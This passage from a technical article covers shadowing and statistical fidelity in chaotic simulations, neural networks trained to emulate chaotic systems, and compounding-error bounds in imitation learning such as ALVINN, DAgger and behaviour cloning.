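More precise arithmetic helps less as the exponent approaches zero. Cutting the error to a tenth makes the wait almost four times as long at 60 per cent, but only about twice as long at 55 per cent.

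In *Shadowing in linear skew products*, Tikhomirov (2014) reduces shadowing in a system of this type to the gambler's ruin problem, which concerns how likely a player is to run out of money in a long series of bets. The result indicates that the square-root conjecture does not carry over to higher dimensions. How long a shadow lasts also depends heavily on where the run starts. According to *Statistics of shadowing time in nonhyperbolic chaotic systems with unstable dimension variability*, the probability of a given lifetime falls off as a power of the lifetime for short lifetimes and exponentially for long ones.

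### Bias in long-run averages

A simulation that loses its shadow can also get long-run averages wrong, which matters even to a user who wants only statistical fidelity. In the Fields Institute's *Shadowing breakdown and large simulation errors*, Timothy Sauer outlines a proposed scaling law that gives the bias as a function of the one-step error. The bias is the difference between the correct long-run average and the one the simulation can be expected to produce.

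Coin tosses also show how such a law can arise. Suppose two coupled parts should move exactly together, so the true gap between them is always zero. Any gap doubles at 46 per cent of steps and halves at 54 per cent, so it shrinks on average. Rounding keeps the gap from falling below 2^−53, about 10^−16, and the system's own limits keep it from rising above 1. The gap is usually far too small to see, but occasionally a series of doublings brings it to full size. Its long-run average is about 7 × 10^−5, some 660 billion times the one-step error. This bias is roughly proportional to the one-step error raised to the power 0.23, so making it ten times smaller requires one-step errors about 20,000 times smaller.

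Real simulations can be this bad. Kraut's *Comment on "Shadowability of Statistical Averages in Chaotic Systems"* cites a 2002 paper by Sauer in which the error in an average was up to 10^12 times the one-step error, although the run never left the attractor. Kraut contrasts this with systems where noise affects averages only modestly. In the rule x → ax + b with a between 0 and 1, random noise of variance D raises the long-run average of x² by D/(1 − a²), which is about 2D when a = 0.7.

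### Shadows that last for ever and mislead

Even a perfect shadow does not guarantee correct averages. On the doubling map, the true orbit from 0.3 ends in a cycle of four values that average 0.5. A computer in double precision cannot store 0.3 exactly, so it starts about 10^−17 away. Each step then drops a binary digit without rounding. After 54 steps no digits are left, and the state stays at 0. The run is an exact orbit of the doubling map from a start extremely close to 0.3, yet its long-run average is 0.

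Chandramoorthy and Wang (2020), in *On the probability of finding a nonphysical solution through shadowing*, call an orbit *physical* if its long-run averages converge and stay the same under almost any small change to its starting point. In a typical chaotic system, almost every starting point gives a physical orbit. The exceptions include periodic orbits, whose error depends on which average is measured. In the Lorenz system, the average of the third variable is 23.67 on a physical orbit and between 23.05 and 23.37 on three periodic ones. For another average, which depends on rare visits to low values, the periodic orbits are wrong by factors of more than 10^16.

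Other exceptions never repeat, and so look as chaotic as a physical orbit. Chandramoorthy and Wang build them from the tent map with slope 2, which sends x to 2x if x is below 1 and to 4 − 2x if x is between 1 and 2. If the starting number is written in binary as d₀.d₁d₂d₃…, then d₀ is 0 in the lower half of the range and 1 in the upper half. In the lower half, a step of the map moves every digit one place to the left. In the upper half, it also swaps all the 0s and 1s, which doesn't change whether two neighbouring digits match. So the orbit's next state is in the lower half exactly when the first two digits of the starting number match, the state after that is in the lower half exactly when the second and third digits match, and so on. The starting number's digits therefore determine the whole sequence of halves that the orbit will visit.

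For example, 1.765625 is 1.110001 in binary, followed by zeros. The first six pairs of neighbouring digits are same, same, different, same, same, different. The orbit goes to 0.46875, 0.9375, 1.875, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which are in the lower, lower, upper, lower, lower and upper halves.

If we choose a starting number at random, its digits behave like fair coin tosses. Neighbouring digits match half the time, and the orbit spends equal time in the two halves of the interval. If we instead choose the digits so that each repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, we get a true orbit of the tent map that never settles into a cycle but spends 90 per cent of its steps in the lower half. With a probability of 0.5001, the orbit would be almost impossible to distinguish from a physical one.

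We cannot ignore these orbits, even though the chance of picking such a start at random is zero, because we do not pick a shadow at random. Chandramoorthy and Wang tilt the tent map slightly by moving its peak from x = 1 to x = 1 + s, where s is small. This changes the rule's output by at most 2s. A typical run of the tilted map spreads evenly over the range from 0 to 2, so it is to the left of the peak for a share (1 + s)/2 of its steps. The true tent-map orbit that shadows it must be to the left of its own peak at the same steps. With s = 0.1, the shadow of almost every run therefore spends 55 per cent of its time in the lower half.

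The tilted map is a mild case, because the shadow's excess disappears as s goes to zero. Only the shadow is statistically unfaithful. The imitation itself has exactly the right frequencies, since a typical orbit of the original tent map also spreads evenly.

Their *plucked* tent map does more damage. It replaces the straight sides of the tent with a fine zigzag whose slopes, at s = 0.1, alternate between about 1.82 and 2.22. Raising a second setting, n, by one makes the zigzag finer and halves its distance from the original. At n = 20, the two rules never differ by more than 5 × 10^−8. Yet a typical run of the plucked map spends 45 per cent of its time in the lower half, whatever the value of n. A true tent-map orbit stays within 5 × 10^−8 of this run for ever, but it is an untypical one, in which neighbouring digits differ 55 per cent of the time.

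The plucked map shows that a simulated run can have the wrong averages even when a true orbit, its shadow, stays near it. The shadow's averages can be wrong too, since they agree closely with the run's, at least for quantities that vary smoothly with the state. People who defend simulations by shadowing argue that the run's averages must be nearly correct because almost all true orbits have the correct averages. This argument also requires the shadow to be typical, which the shadowing lemma does not guarantee. An arbitrarily small one-step error does not guarantee correct averages either. The zigzag's slopes stay about 10 per cent away from the original's at every n, so the plucked map never meets the condition on derivatives in structural stability.

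Chandramoorthy and Wang conclude that we cannot trust the long-run averages of chaotic simulations. Their examples show that there is no general guarantee, but not that ordinary rounding acts like the zigzag. Their evidence on the Lorenz system is less direct. They fit a one-variable map to successive peaks of the motion and compare parameter settings that differ by far more than a rounding error, such as 10 and 15 for one parameter.

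### Why simulated averages are usually right

Corless (2025) is more optimistic in *Numerical Methods for Chaotic ODE*. He solved the Lorenz equations twice with a standard program, setting the error tolerance to 10^−8 and then to 10^−9. At time 50, the first variable was 2.04 in one run and −3.41 in the other, but the two plots of the attractor looked the same. Almost any reputable method gives a plot that looks like these.

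Corless explains this with *backward error analysis*, which means finding the slightly different equations that a run solves exactly, rather than measuring how far the run is from the true solution of the given equations. He puts the computed curve back into the Lorenz equations and measures what is left over, called the *residual*. The largest residual was 1.57 × 10^−4 at a tolerance of 10^−8, and 3.67 × 10^−6 at a tolerance of 10^−10. Each run is therefore an exact solution of the Lorenz equations with a small, continually changing disturbance added.

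This explains the correct averages only if small disturbances barely change them. Corless argues that any useful model must have this property, because every model leaves out small effects, and its results "cannot be sensitive to trucks passing by the laboratory". This argument gives good reason to expect the property in models that have already agreed with experiments, but it doesn't prove that any particular system has it, and it gives little reassurance about a system that nobody has compared with experiments.

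The Gauss map sends x to the fractional part of 1/x. Corless proved that every computed orbit of this map has a true orbit that stays close to it for ever, starting no more than four rounding units away. But a computer has only finitely many numbers (8-bit numbers give just 49 possible states between 0 and 1), so every computed orbit ends in a cycle, while almost all true orbits never repeat. Still, the computed statistics are "not terrible approximations" at ordinary precision. This is partly because cycles are longer at higher precision, but Corless regards a full explanation as an open problem.

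Advanced Science News' *How Accurately Can Digital Computers Model Chaos?* reports that Peter Coveney and colleagues found that computer arithmetic gives wrong results for the generalised Bernoulli map, a relative of the doubling map. They expect the fault to persist in double precision. Poor numerical methods cause trouble more often. Corless simulated the Hénon–Heiles equations, a simple model of a star's motion in a galaxy, with a fixed time step. At a step of 1.175 the motion was regular, but at about 1.234 it looked chaotic, and the chaos came entirely from the method. He could detect this because the true motion conserves energy, while the energy in the chaotic run varied by up to twice its starting value. Where there is no conserved quantity to check, he advises repeating the run with different tolerances to see whether the averages change.

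Errors are most dangerous when they are correlated with the run. A frictionless oscillator barely responds to most small disturbances, but repeated pushes in time with its swings make the swings grow steadily. Engineers use the same effect to steer chaotic systems with tiny, well-timed pushes. Rounding errors usually vary irregularly from one state to the next and act much like noise, but a trained imitator may make the same mistake throughout a region of similar states and repeat it every time the run returns there. The good record of computer arithmetic is therefore only weak evidence that such an imitator's averages will be right.

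## Neural networks trained on one step of a chaotic system

Park and colleagues trained neural networks on single steps of chaotic systems, then ran the networks for many steps to check whether they reproduced the systems' long-run averages. They used shadowing theory to explain the results.

The main system their networks imitate is the Lorenz system, which they advance by 0.01 units of time per step. They trained the networks on 10,000 states along an orbit and measured the one-step error on 8,000 others. Each network is a *neural ODE*, which outputs how fast the three variables are changing. A standard numerical solver then computes the next state from those rates.

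### Matching the next state or its derivatives too

Ordinary training penalises the squared distance between the network's next state and the original's. Park and colleagues compared this with *derivative matching*, which also penalises errors in the *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the present one. With three variables it has nine entries, each giving the effect of a small change in one variable now on one variable at the next step. If F is the original's rule, G is the network's, and DF and DG are their Jacobians, derivative matching minimises the average over the training states of

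‖G(x) − F(x)‖² + λ‖DG(x) − DF(x)‖².

The constant λ sets the weight of the second term, and for the Lorenz system it was 500.

After training, each network ran on its own output for 50,000 steps. The table compares these runs with the true system for three standard network designs. The distance between distributions is the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. For scale, the Lorenz attractor is roughly 40 units across.

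| Network | Training | Distance from the true distribution | Error in the Lyapunov exponents | Error in the average state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Next state only | 18.97 | 9.70 | 15.22 |
| Fully connected | Derivatives too | 0.68 | 0.012 | 0.65 |
| Residual | Next state only | 1.36 | 10.85 | 0.78 |
| Residual | Derivatives too | 0.14 | 0.011 | 0.06 |
| Fourier | Next state only | 10.54 | 22.16 | 9.43 |
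| Fourier | Derivatives too | 1.31 | 0.051 | 0.97 |

The fully connected network improved most, but derivative matching also cut its average one-step error from 1.03 to 0.10 per cent. The residual network is a fairer comparison because its one-step error fell only from 1.31 to 0.69 per cent. Its error in the exponents still fell about a thousandfold, and its distance from the true distribution about tenfold. Derivative matching does have the advantage of more data from each training state, twelve numbers instead of three.

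Almost all of the error in the exponents comes from the shrinking direction. The true exponents are about 0.9, 0 and −14.5, while an ordinarily trained network had 0.87, 0.01 and −4.8. Nearby runs of that network separate at nearly the right speed, so a test of how chaotic it is would reveal little error. But in one unit of time the Lorenz system reduces a gap in the shrinking direction by a factor of about two million, while the network reduces it by a factor of only about 120, so disturbances that should vanish almost at once last longer in the network.

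The attractor is extremely thin in that direction, so states on it carry little information about how fast gaps there shrink. But networks trained the ordinary way still produced the wrong statistics when their training data included states off the attractor.

Training on several steps at once helps somewhat. An error at one step passes through the Jacobian at the next, so a score over many steps also depends indirectly on the derivatives. With 50-step training, the fully connected network's distance from the true distribution was 1.42 and its shrinking exponent was −9.9. The number of steps needed careful tuning, because a small change could make training unstable.

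The contrast also appeared in a system with 127 variables, a discretised version of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes chaotic waves. The best derivative-matched network reproduced more than half of the first 64 exponents to within 10 per cent, compared with two for the best ordinary network.

A network can also reproduce a system's statistics after learning the wrong rule. Park and colleagues trained a generative model of the Lorenz system, with a small random term in the model. With 614,400 training samples, the model reproduced the system's distribution well. But when they switched off the random term, the model's leading Lyapunov exponent fell from 0.84 to −0.44, so the rule it had learned was not chaotic without the noise.

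### What the theorem assumes

The theorem in the paper gives conditions under which a learned imitator has statistical fidelity. The argument runs as follows.

1. Assume that the original is hyperbolic, with the same bounds on its rates everywhere.
2. Assume that, at every state the rollout visits, the network's next state is within ε₀ of the original's and its Jacobian is within ε₁. This has to hold for most starting states.
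3. The rollout is then a pseudo-orbit, so the contraction argument behind the shadowing lemma gives a true orbit that stays within δ of it.
4. For any quantity that changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the averages over the rollout and over its shadow differ by at most δ.
5. Assume that the shadow is typical, meaning that its long-run distribution is within ε₂ of the one that almost every true orbit has.
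6. Adding the two distances puts the rollout's distribution within ε₂ + δ of the original's.

Low test error does not establish the second assumption, because a rollout can leave the states that were tested. The assumption about typical shadows is even stronger, because step 4 already makes the rollout's averages agree with the shadow's, so assuming that the shadow has the right averages comes close to assuming the conclusion. Park and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that the link between atypical shadows and statistics that are sensitive to small changes in the rule is not fully understood.

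They also use the theorem to explain why derivative matching works. But the shadowing lemma requires only that errors in the state be small, so the argument holds without the bound on the Jacobian. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem that accurate derivatives help.

Derivative matching failed in one experiment, where a network was trained to imitate the plucked tent map. In the discussion of computer simulations, that map was itself an imitator of the ordinary tent map. The version used here has a coarser zigzag, with slopes that alternate between 10 and about 1.1, and its true Lyapunov exponent is 0.32. The learned map looked reasonably accurate, but its exponent was 0.58 with ordinary training and 0.50 with derivative matching.

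The steep pieces cover only a tenth of the range, so the exponent depends heavily on how often a run visits them. A run that spent 18 per cent of its steps there instead of 10 per cent would have an exponent of 0.50. Park and colleagues suggest untypical shadows as a possible cause, though rounded corners in the learned zigzag could also contribute. On a milder version of the map, ordinary training came closer to the true exponent than derivative matching did.

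### Correct statistics and false attractors

In *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems*, Louw and Ortega (2025) start from structural stability instead. They follow a whole distribution of starting states and ask whether the imitator's distribution stays near the original's.

Suppose the original is structurally stable and *mixing*, so that any reasonable spread of starting states eventually settles into the same distribution. If the imitator's values and derivatives are close enough to the original's, both systems' distributions settle down. The distance between these distributions depends on how far states move under the relabelling that matches the two sets of orbits. For a slightly stronger form of structural stability, a good enough imitator makes this distance as small as we like, for runs of any length.

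The theorem also requires the relabelling to preserve which sets of starts have zero probability. This condition serves much the same purpose as assuming that shadows are typical. The tilted tent map fails it, because its relabelling sends almost every start to one whose tent-map orbit is untypical. Yet the tilted map's own statistics are correct, so the condition is probably stronger than necessary.

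Louw and Ortega tested the idea on the Lorenz system, which is not structurally stable. They used an *echo state network*, which has fixed random connections between 1,000 internal variables and trains only its output layer. They fed it 1,000 true states from each of 1,000 runs on one wing of the attractor, then let it continue on its own for 3,000 steps.

The network lost path fidelity after about 18 *Lyapunov times*, when its predictions were as far from the truth as an unrelated run would be. A Lyapunov time is the time a small gap takes to grow 2.7-fold. The error in the distribution stopped growing after about nine Lyapunov times, at roughly a thirtieth of the distance between distributions on the two wings. So the theorem's conclusion held for a system that does not meet the theorem's conditions. A likely reason is that the Lorenz attractor stays mixing under small enough changes to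 the rule and its derivatives, as an earlier proof showed.

However, some of the trained networks had *false attractors*, which are cycles or resting points away from the Lorenz attractor where runs from some starting states ended up. The Lorenz system has no such attractors at these settings. In a well-trained network, runs that began on the true attractor did not end up in a false one. A test that starts every run from a recorded state could therefore miss a false attractor, and the user would find it only when something unusual pushed a run away from familiar states.

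### Predicting error growth before a run

We can measure some of an imitator's reactions to disturbances without running it for long. Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, examined 29 learned emulators of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, with 1,024 grid points and a time step of 0.001. While the error e is small, one step changes it approximately to

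ε + Je,

where ε is the new one-step error and J is the network's Jacobian. Training reduces ε but puts no direct limit on J. An *eigenvalue* of J is the factor by which J multiplies an error that points in one of certain special directions. If the largest eigenvalue is greater than 1 in size, some errors grow even when the network makes no new ones.

Two of the emulators output the next state directly, and their largest eigenvalues were 1.049 and 1.062. If errors grew by those factors at every step, they would be about 120 and 410 times larger after 100 steps. Both emulators stopped tracking the original within tens to hundreds of steps. The other 27 output a rate of change, as a neural ODE does. Two representative ones had largest eigenvalues of 1.0002, which would increase an error by only 2 per cent over 100 steps. Their errors grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and one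 tracked the original for about 10,000 steps. A learned robot controller can be unstable for the same reason as the direct emulators.

Ainslie and colleagues predict the error with the sum given earlier for the rule x → ax, setting a to the largest eigenvalue at the starting state. After ten steps, the formula fits the emulators that output a rate of change. But with a = 1.0002 it gives 10.009 times the one-step error, almost the same as adding up ten one-step errors, so this check is a weak test of amplification.

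An eigenvalue near 1 is not evidence of faithful learning either, because a network that outputs a rate of change, which the solver then multiplies by 0.001, will have eigenvalues near 1 almost whatever it has learned. Testing faithfulness requires comparing the network's eigenvalues with the original system's. The two match well for growth, because the linear part of the original equation implies a largest eigenvalue of 1.00025.

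Like the ordinarily trained Lorenz networks, the emulators reproduce shrinkage poorly and growth much better. The equation wipes out the finest ripples within a single step, while the emulators leave them almost unchanged. Several emulators drifted away in the longest runs despite having eigenvalues near 1, because their one-step errors were too large and kept adding up.

### Learned cycles that run fast or slow

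Some originals settle into a regular cycle, such as a heartbeat or a chemical oscillation. A disturbance that pushes the state off the cycle fades, but one that moves it ahead or behind along the cycle does not. For such originals, Li and Matzakos (2026), in *Long-Time Trajectory Approximation via SA-NODEs*, prove that the error after time t is at most

Cε(1 + t/T),

where T is the length of the cycle, ε is the error over one cycle, and C does not depend on t. The learned system must also pull nearby runs back towards its own cycle at a definite rate, which someone has to check after training.

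*Phase drift* is the term that grows. If the learned cycle takes 0.1 per cent too long, the imitator is half a cycle behind after 500 rounds, although it has passed through the right states in the right order. An imitator with this lag can still satisfy shadowing in continuous time, but not path fidelity. Whether the lag matters depends on the use. An imitated clerk with a daily cycle of 24 hours and ten minutes would be starting work at midnight within a few months, unless the morning's letters kept resetting the cycle.

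The networks that Li and Matzakos deployed fall outside this theorem because they receive a repeating clock signal as an extra input. For them the paper proves a weaker guarantee, that the run stays near the cycle but not necessarily in phase. It also shows that such a network cannot both have a very small error over one cycle and strongly pull all nearby runs together. The original system returns every point of the cycle to itself after one full cycle, so two runs an hour apart stay an hour apart, and a network that pulled them into step would be making an error.

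For originals without a stable cycle, the paper's remedy is to restart the network from the true state at intervals. If training keeps the error within a tolerance between restarts, the error stays within that tolerance for the whole run. For an imitation of a person, this would mean asking the real person to supply the true state at each restart.

### Learning reactions from neighbouring states

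Park and colleagues could match derivatives because they knew the Lorenz equations, but someone with only recordings does not know the true Jacobian. Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026), in *Watch your neighbors*, get similar information from the recordings. For each recorded state, they find others nearby, look up where those states went next, and train the network to spread or squeeze the group as the real system did.

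When the data are noisy, the noise hides how the gap between two very close recorded states changes. The method therefore ignores neighbours closer than eight times the estimated noise, and it makes each neighbourhood large enough to hold about 5 per cent of the data on average.

Ko and colleagues tested the method on the Lorenz system and two larger chaotic systems. With 10 per cent noise in the Lorenz data, ordinary training learned the rates of change moderately well, but its Jacobians were "completely erroneous". Training on neighbours gave the most accurate Jacobians and Lyapunov exponents. Another method, DySLIM, which directly penalises errors in the long-run distribution, gave slightly better statistics but worse Jacobians. The researchers chose the settings for both methods using noise-free data, which a real application would not have.

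When there was little noise, ordinary training also learned the attractor, so it did better here than in the Lorenz results above. This may be because the training here scored ten steps at a time and used 50 separate runs. Ordinary training can therefore succeed, but we cannot tell from its one-step error whether it has.

### What a test on words would need

An imitator's low error on the next step is weak evidence that it will stay faithful over a long run, unless it also amplifies and damps the same small disturbances as the original.

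Suppose an irritating remark in a letter shifts the next decision of both a person and their imitator by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect shrinks by 10 per cent with each further decision in the person, but grows by 1 per cent in the imitator. One decision later, the two effects differ by 0.0011, which no ordinary accuracy score would detect. After 400 decisions, or about four days at the pace assumed earlier, the effect has vanished in the person and is more than 0.5 in the imitator.

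Testing this directly is hard when the states are words, because a text has no derivatives. Louw and Ortega use Yuri Kifer's version of the Lyapunov exponent, which requires only a distance between states. It compares the later gap between two runs with their starting gap, as the starting gap shrinks to zero. But only finitely many different texts fit in a context window, so there is a smallest possible gap and the definition does not apply. A test would have to use disturbances of a definite size, such as one changed sentence.

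It would also need a measure of distance that reflects meaning, because a small edit such as adding "not" to a promise may change everything that follows, while a complete rewording may have no effect.

Chance is a further problem, and Louw and Ortega leave open the theory for systems that involve it. Replies to the same text vary, so the test has to compare the spread of replies to the two versions. If the changed sentence raises the chance of accepting a request from 50 to 55 per cent, detecting that reliably takes about 1,600 replies to each version. An imitator can supply them in an afternoon, but a person would remember the earlier rounds and could not start again from the same state.

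One alternative is to ask many people once each, but this measures how a group reacts rather than how one person does. Another is to search one person's records for pairs of similar situations, as Ko and colleagues do with recorded states. Their systems have three to six variables, so each state has plenty of neighbours. A person's letters vary in far more ways and leave out much of the person's inner state.

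The test would also have to cover situations the imitator creates for itself, since false attractors may lie far from anything in the records. For those, the person would read what the imitator had written so far and continue from there for several exchanges. Some people would get the version with the changed sentence and others the version without it, or the same person would answer both, with a gap long enough to forget the first.

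## Learning to drive and play games from demonstrations

Nobody can write down the rule a driver follows, so an imitator has to learn from recordings of driving. Dean Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. It took in a coarse video image and a laser range scan and chose one of 45 steering directions. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes, and it then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. He hoped to train later versions on a human driver, but warned that the network would need examples of getting back to the middle of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving.

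Two years later, Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reported a version that learned from a person in about five minutes of driving. A good driver stays near the centre of the road, so the recordings contained almost no views from the edge. Pomerleau's software made up for this by shifting and rotating each camera image into 14 extra views, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres off course and pointing up to 6 degrees the wrong way. For each view it used geometry to calculate the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver was heading for, so the driver never had to demonstrate corrections. Networks trained this way drove at up to 20 miles per hour, and for up to half a mile.

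One of these networks learned to drive on a dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, because it had learned to steer by the ditch, which was now on its left. Its good driving on the outward trip had not revealed this reliance on the ditch.

Much larger data sets did not remove the problem. The Register (2018) described a driving model that Waymo, the self-driving car company, had trained on the equivalent of 30 million examples. The model handled stop signs and traffic lights, but it drove badly when researchers nudged it off its path or put it close to a collision. Two Waymo researchers explained that those exact situations might never have appeared in the training data.

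### Why the loss can grow with the square of the horizon

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved an upper limit on the cost of such mistakes. Let ε now stand for the share of the expert's steps on which the imitator would choose a different action. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, so a run of H steps has a total cost of at most H. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the limit follows from a four-part argument.

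1. Along one of the expert's runs, the imitator disagrees on εH steps on average.
2. The chance that it disagrees anywhere in the run is therefore at most εH.
3. Up to the first disagreement, the imitator does exactly what the expert would do. So the chance that its own rollout contains a mistake is also at most εH.
4. A rollout with a mistake costs at most H more than the expert's run would have.

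The average extra cost is therefore at most εH × H, or εH². Doubling the horizon quadruples this limit, because a mistake becomes twice as likely and can add twice as much cost.

For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 10 out of a possible 100. The loss reaches 10 if all the disagreements fall on the first step, since one run in ten then goes wrong from the start. If a mistake is equally likely at every step and the imitator never recovers, the loss is

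εH + ε(1 − ε)(H − 1) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(H−1),

a sum that Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use to explain the bound. Here it comes to about 4.9.

Even a small mistake can have this effect. Suppose every answer is yes or no and depends on the answer before it, so that one slip makes all later answers wrong until a second slip makes them right again. If the imitator slips only once in a thousand steps (ε = 0.001), about 4.7 of its first 100 answers will still be wrong on average.

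The extra cost is far smaller if mistakes are easy to repair. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove that the extra cost is then at most uεH. With u = 1, this bound is 0.1 instead of 10. But ε now has to be the share of mistakes in the states that the *imitator* reaches, and behaviour cloning measures it only in the states that the expert reaches. Pomerleau's network had to learn how to steer back to the middle of the road, which the driver it imitated could always do.

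### DAgger: asking the expert about the imitator's states

Ross and colleagues proposed getting the missing examples from the expert. Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works in rounds:

1. Record the expert and train an imitator on the recordings.
2. Let the imitator act, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

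The guarantee comes from online learning, the study of predictions made in rounds against changing data. Under some conditions on how training scores mistakes, retraining on all the data so far is a *no-regret* strategy, which means its average error over many rounds comes close to that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. So if some policy could match the expert on nearly all the states collected, at least one of the trained policies nearly matches the expert on the states it reaches itself. Its error rate on those states is the ε in the bound uεH. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uH.

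The researchers tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track floating in space that the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering, and a simple linear controller learned to steer from images shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were similar and rarely showed the driver recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart never fell off. With an earlier interactive method, which mixes the policies from all its rounds at random, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

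In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The imitator saw only features of the screen and its own last few actions. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right against one. The cloned player often got stuck in that position. DAgger's early players also got stuck, but the planner then labelled those moments with the actions it would take, and later players learned to jump free. They travelled about 3,000 units in stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

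A third test, on handwriting recognition, shows that the benefit of DAgger depends on how strongly a program's outputs affect its later inputs. The program read words letter by letter, using its guess at each letter to help with the next. It got 83.6 per cent of the letters right with ordinary training and 85.5 per cent with DAgger, compared with 82 per cent when it read each letter alone. DAgger had little compounding error to remove because each guess affected only a small part of the next input.

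DAgger doesn't consider how serious a mistake is. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014), by two of DAgger's inventors, notes that such methods neither need nor benefit from this information. A driver trained this way may work as hard to avoid a harmless wobble on an empty road as the same wobble beside a cliff. The paper's extension asks the expert how bad the consequences of each action would be, which is harder for a person to answer than "what would you do?"

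### Recoverability and contraction

Later work calls u the *recoverability* parameter. It is close to 1 when the expert can correct any mistake almost immediately, and can be as large as H when a mistake is permanent. For example, someone can apologise the day after sending a curt letter, but may not be able to take back a resignation.

Contraction is one way to get a small u. Ross and colleagues point out that if the expert's behaviour shrinks the effect of the starting state by a factor a < 1 at every step, u is at most of order 1/(1 − a), the same factor as in the error sum for the rule x → ax. If a = 0.9 and the loss at each step equals the gap, a single push of one unit adds at most 10 to the total loss, however long the run.

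The expert and the surroundings together produce the contraction here. A road does not bring a car back to its centre, so the gap between the car and the centre line shrinks only because the driver steers. An imitator that copies the driver's steering on the centre line but not the corrections has the same small one-step error on the recordings as one that copies both, but it does not shrink the gap when the car drifts.

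Recoverability can also hold without contraction. The clerk who answers letters in a different order follows a different path all day but does no worse. If the loss counts only the times the imitator acts differently from how the expert would act *in the same state*, u is at most 1. An imitation of a person could score well by that measure while leading a life the real person would never have led, as long as it made each decision as the person would in the same situation.

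### Whole runs instead of single steps

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was a standard argument for letting the expert correct the imitator during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that behaviour cloning can do much better than the bound suggests. It directly limits the chance of a mistake anywhere in a run, whereas the old argument limits the error per step and multiplies it by the number of steps, H.

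In the simplest case, training chooses from a finite set Π of deterministic policies that includes the expert's, and it picks one that agrees with n recorded runs of the expert at every step. A policy is bad if it disagrees with the expert somewhere in more than a share ρ of runs. The chance that a given bad policy agrees with all n recorded runs is at most (1 − ρ)^n. Since Π contains |Π| policies, the chance that at least one bad policy agrees with all of them is at most |Π|(1 − ρ)^n, which is below δ once ρ reaches log(|Π|/δ)/n.

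With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.01, ρ is about 0.0018. So with 99 per cent confidence, the imitator agrees with the expert at every step in at least 99.8 per cent of runs. This bound doesn't depend on the horizon, so it is the same whether a run has a hundred steps or a hundred thousand.

This version fails if the trained policy still makes a few mistakes on the recorded steps, because a small error per step could again be spread over many runs. Foster and colleagues therefore analyse training on *log loss*, which adds up the logarithm of 1/p over all steps, where p is the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. These probabilities multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence of actions, so minimising log loss picks the policy that makes the recorded runs as a whole most likely.

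To compare two policies, they use the *squared Hellinger distance* between the probabilities P and Q that the policies give to whole runs. It is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all possible runs, and it goes from 0, when the policies behave identically, to 2, when they have no run in common. With probability at least 1 − δ, log-loss training brings this distance down to at most

2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

If the expert is deterministic and the total reward for a run is between 0 and R, the imitator's average reward is lower than the expert's by at most 4R times the distance. In a run of H steps that can each earn up to 1, R equals H, so this bound grows in proportion to H instead of H².

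Several conditions stand behind this result:

- The set Π must contain the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues call this *realizability*.
- The size of Π must not grow with the horizon. This is reasonable when the same network makes every decision. If each step has its own separate policy, log|Π| grows in proportion to H and the quadratic loss returns.
- The n recordings must be independent runs of full length. Ten years of a person's letters contain only about 120 separate months, and the months are not independent.
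- The expert must be deterministic for the loss to shrink in proportion to 1/n. If the expert acts partly at random, the loss may shrink only as 1/√n, so making it ten times smaller can take a hundred times as many recordings.

The second condition explains an apparent contradiction with Rajaraman and colleagues, who proved that no method can achieve a loss below order H² in the worst case, even if it can question the expert while learning. They allow the expert to follow a different rule at every step, so what the imitator learns about one step may not help with any other.

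Randomness matters for imitating people, who gave the same answers to a survey only about 80 per cent of the time. For experts whose actions are partly random, the number of recordings needed to keep the total loss below a fixed amount can grow as the square of the horizon, H, when every step earns a reward. Under a condition similar to recoverability, the number grows only as H. The loss as a share of the largest possible reward still does not depend on the horizon.

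When all the conditions hold, DAgger has no general advantage over behaviour cloning in how its loss grows with H, but it can still help in particular cases. Foster and colleagues describe an expert whose first move follows a very complicated random rule and whose second move can correct any first move. Behaviour cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can get the first move wrong and learn the easy correction.

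The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Foster and colleagues trained imitators in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk by moving its joints, and in the Atari game BeamRider, where the player shoots down enemies. They used runs of 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that an expert scored about the same at every length. With the number of recordings fixed, the imitator's loss hardly changed in Walker2d as the runs got longer, and it fell slightly in BeamRider, probably because longer recordings contain more examples.

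The text task was to close a series of brackets in the right order, using exactly H more symbols. The loss did rise with H on this task, and it rose more mildly on a simple car-driving task. Foster and colleagues argue that longer bracket puzzles need a more complicated policy, so the second condition fails. They report that the weights of the expert network grew with H, which fits their explanation, though the size of a network's weights is only an indirect sign of how complicated its policy is.

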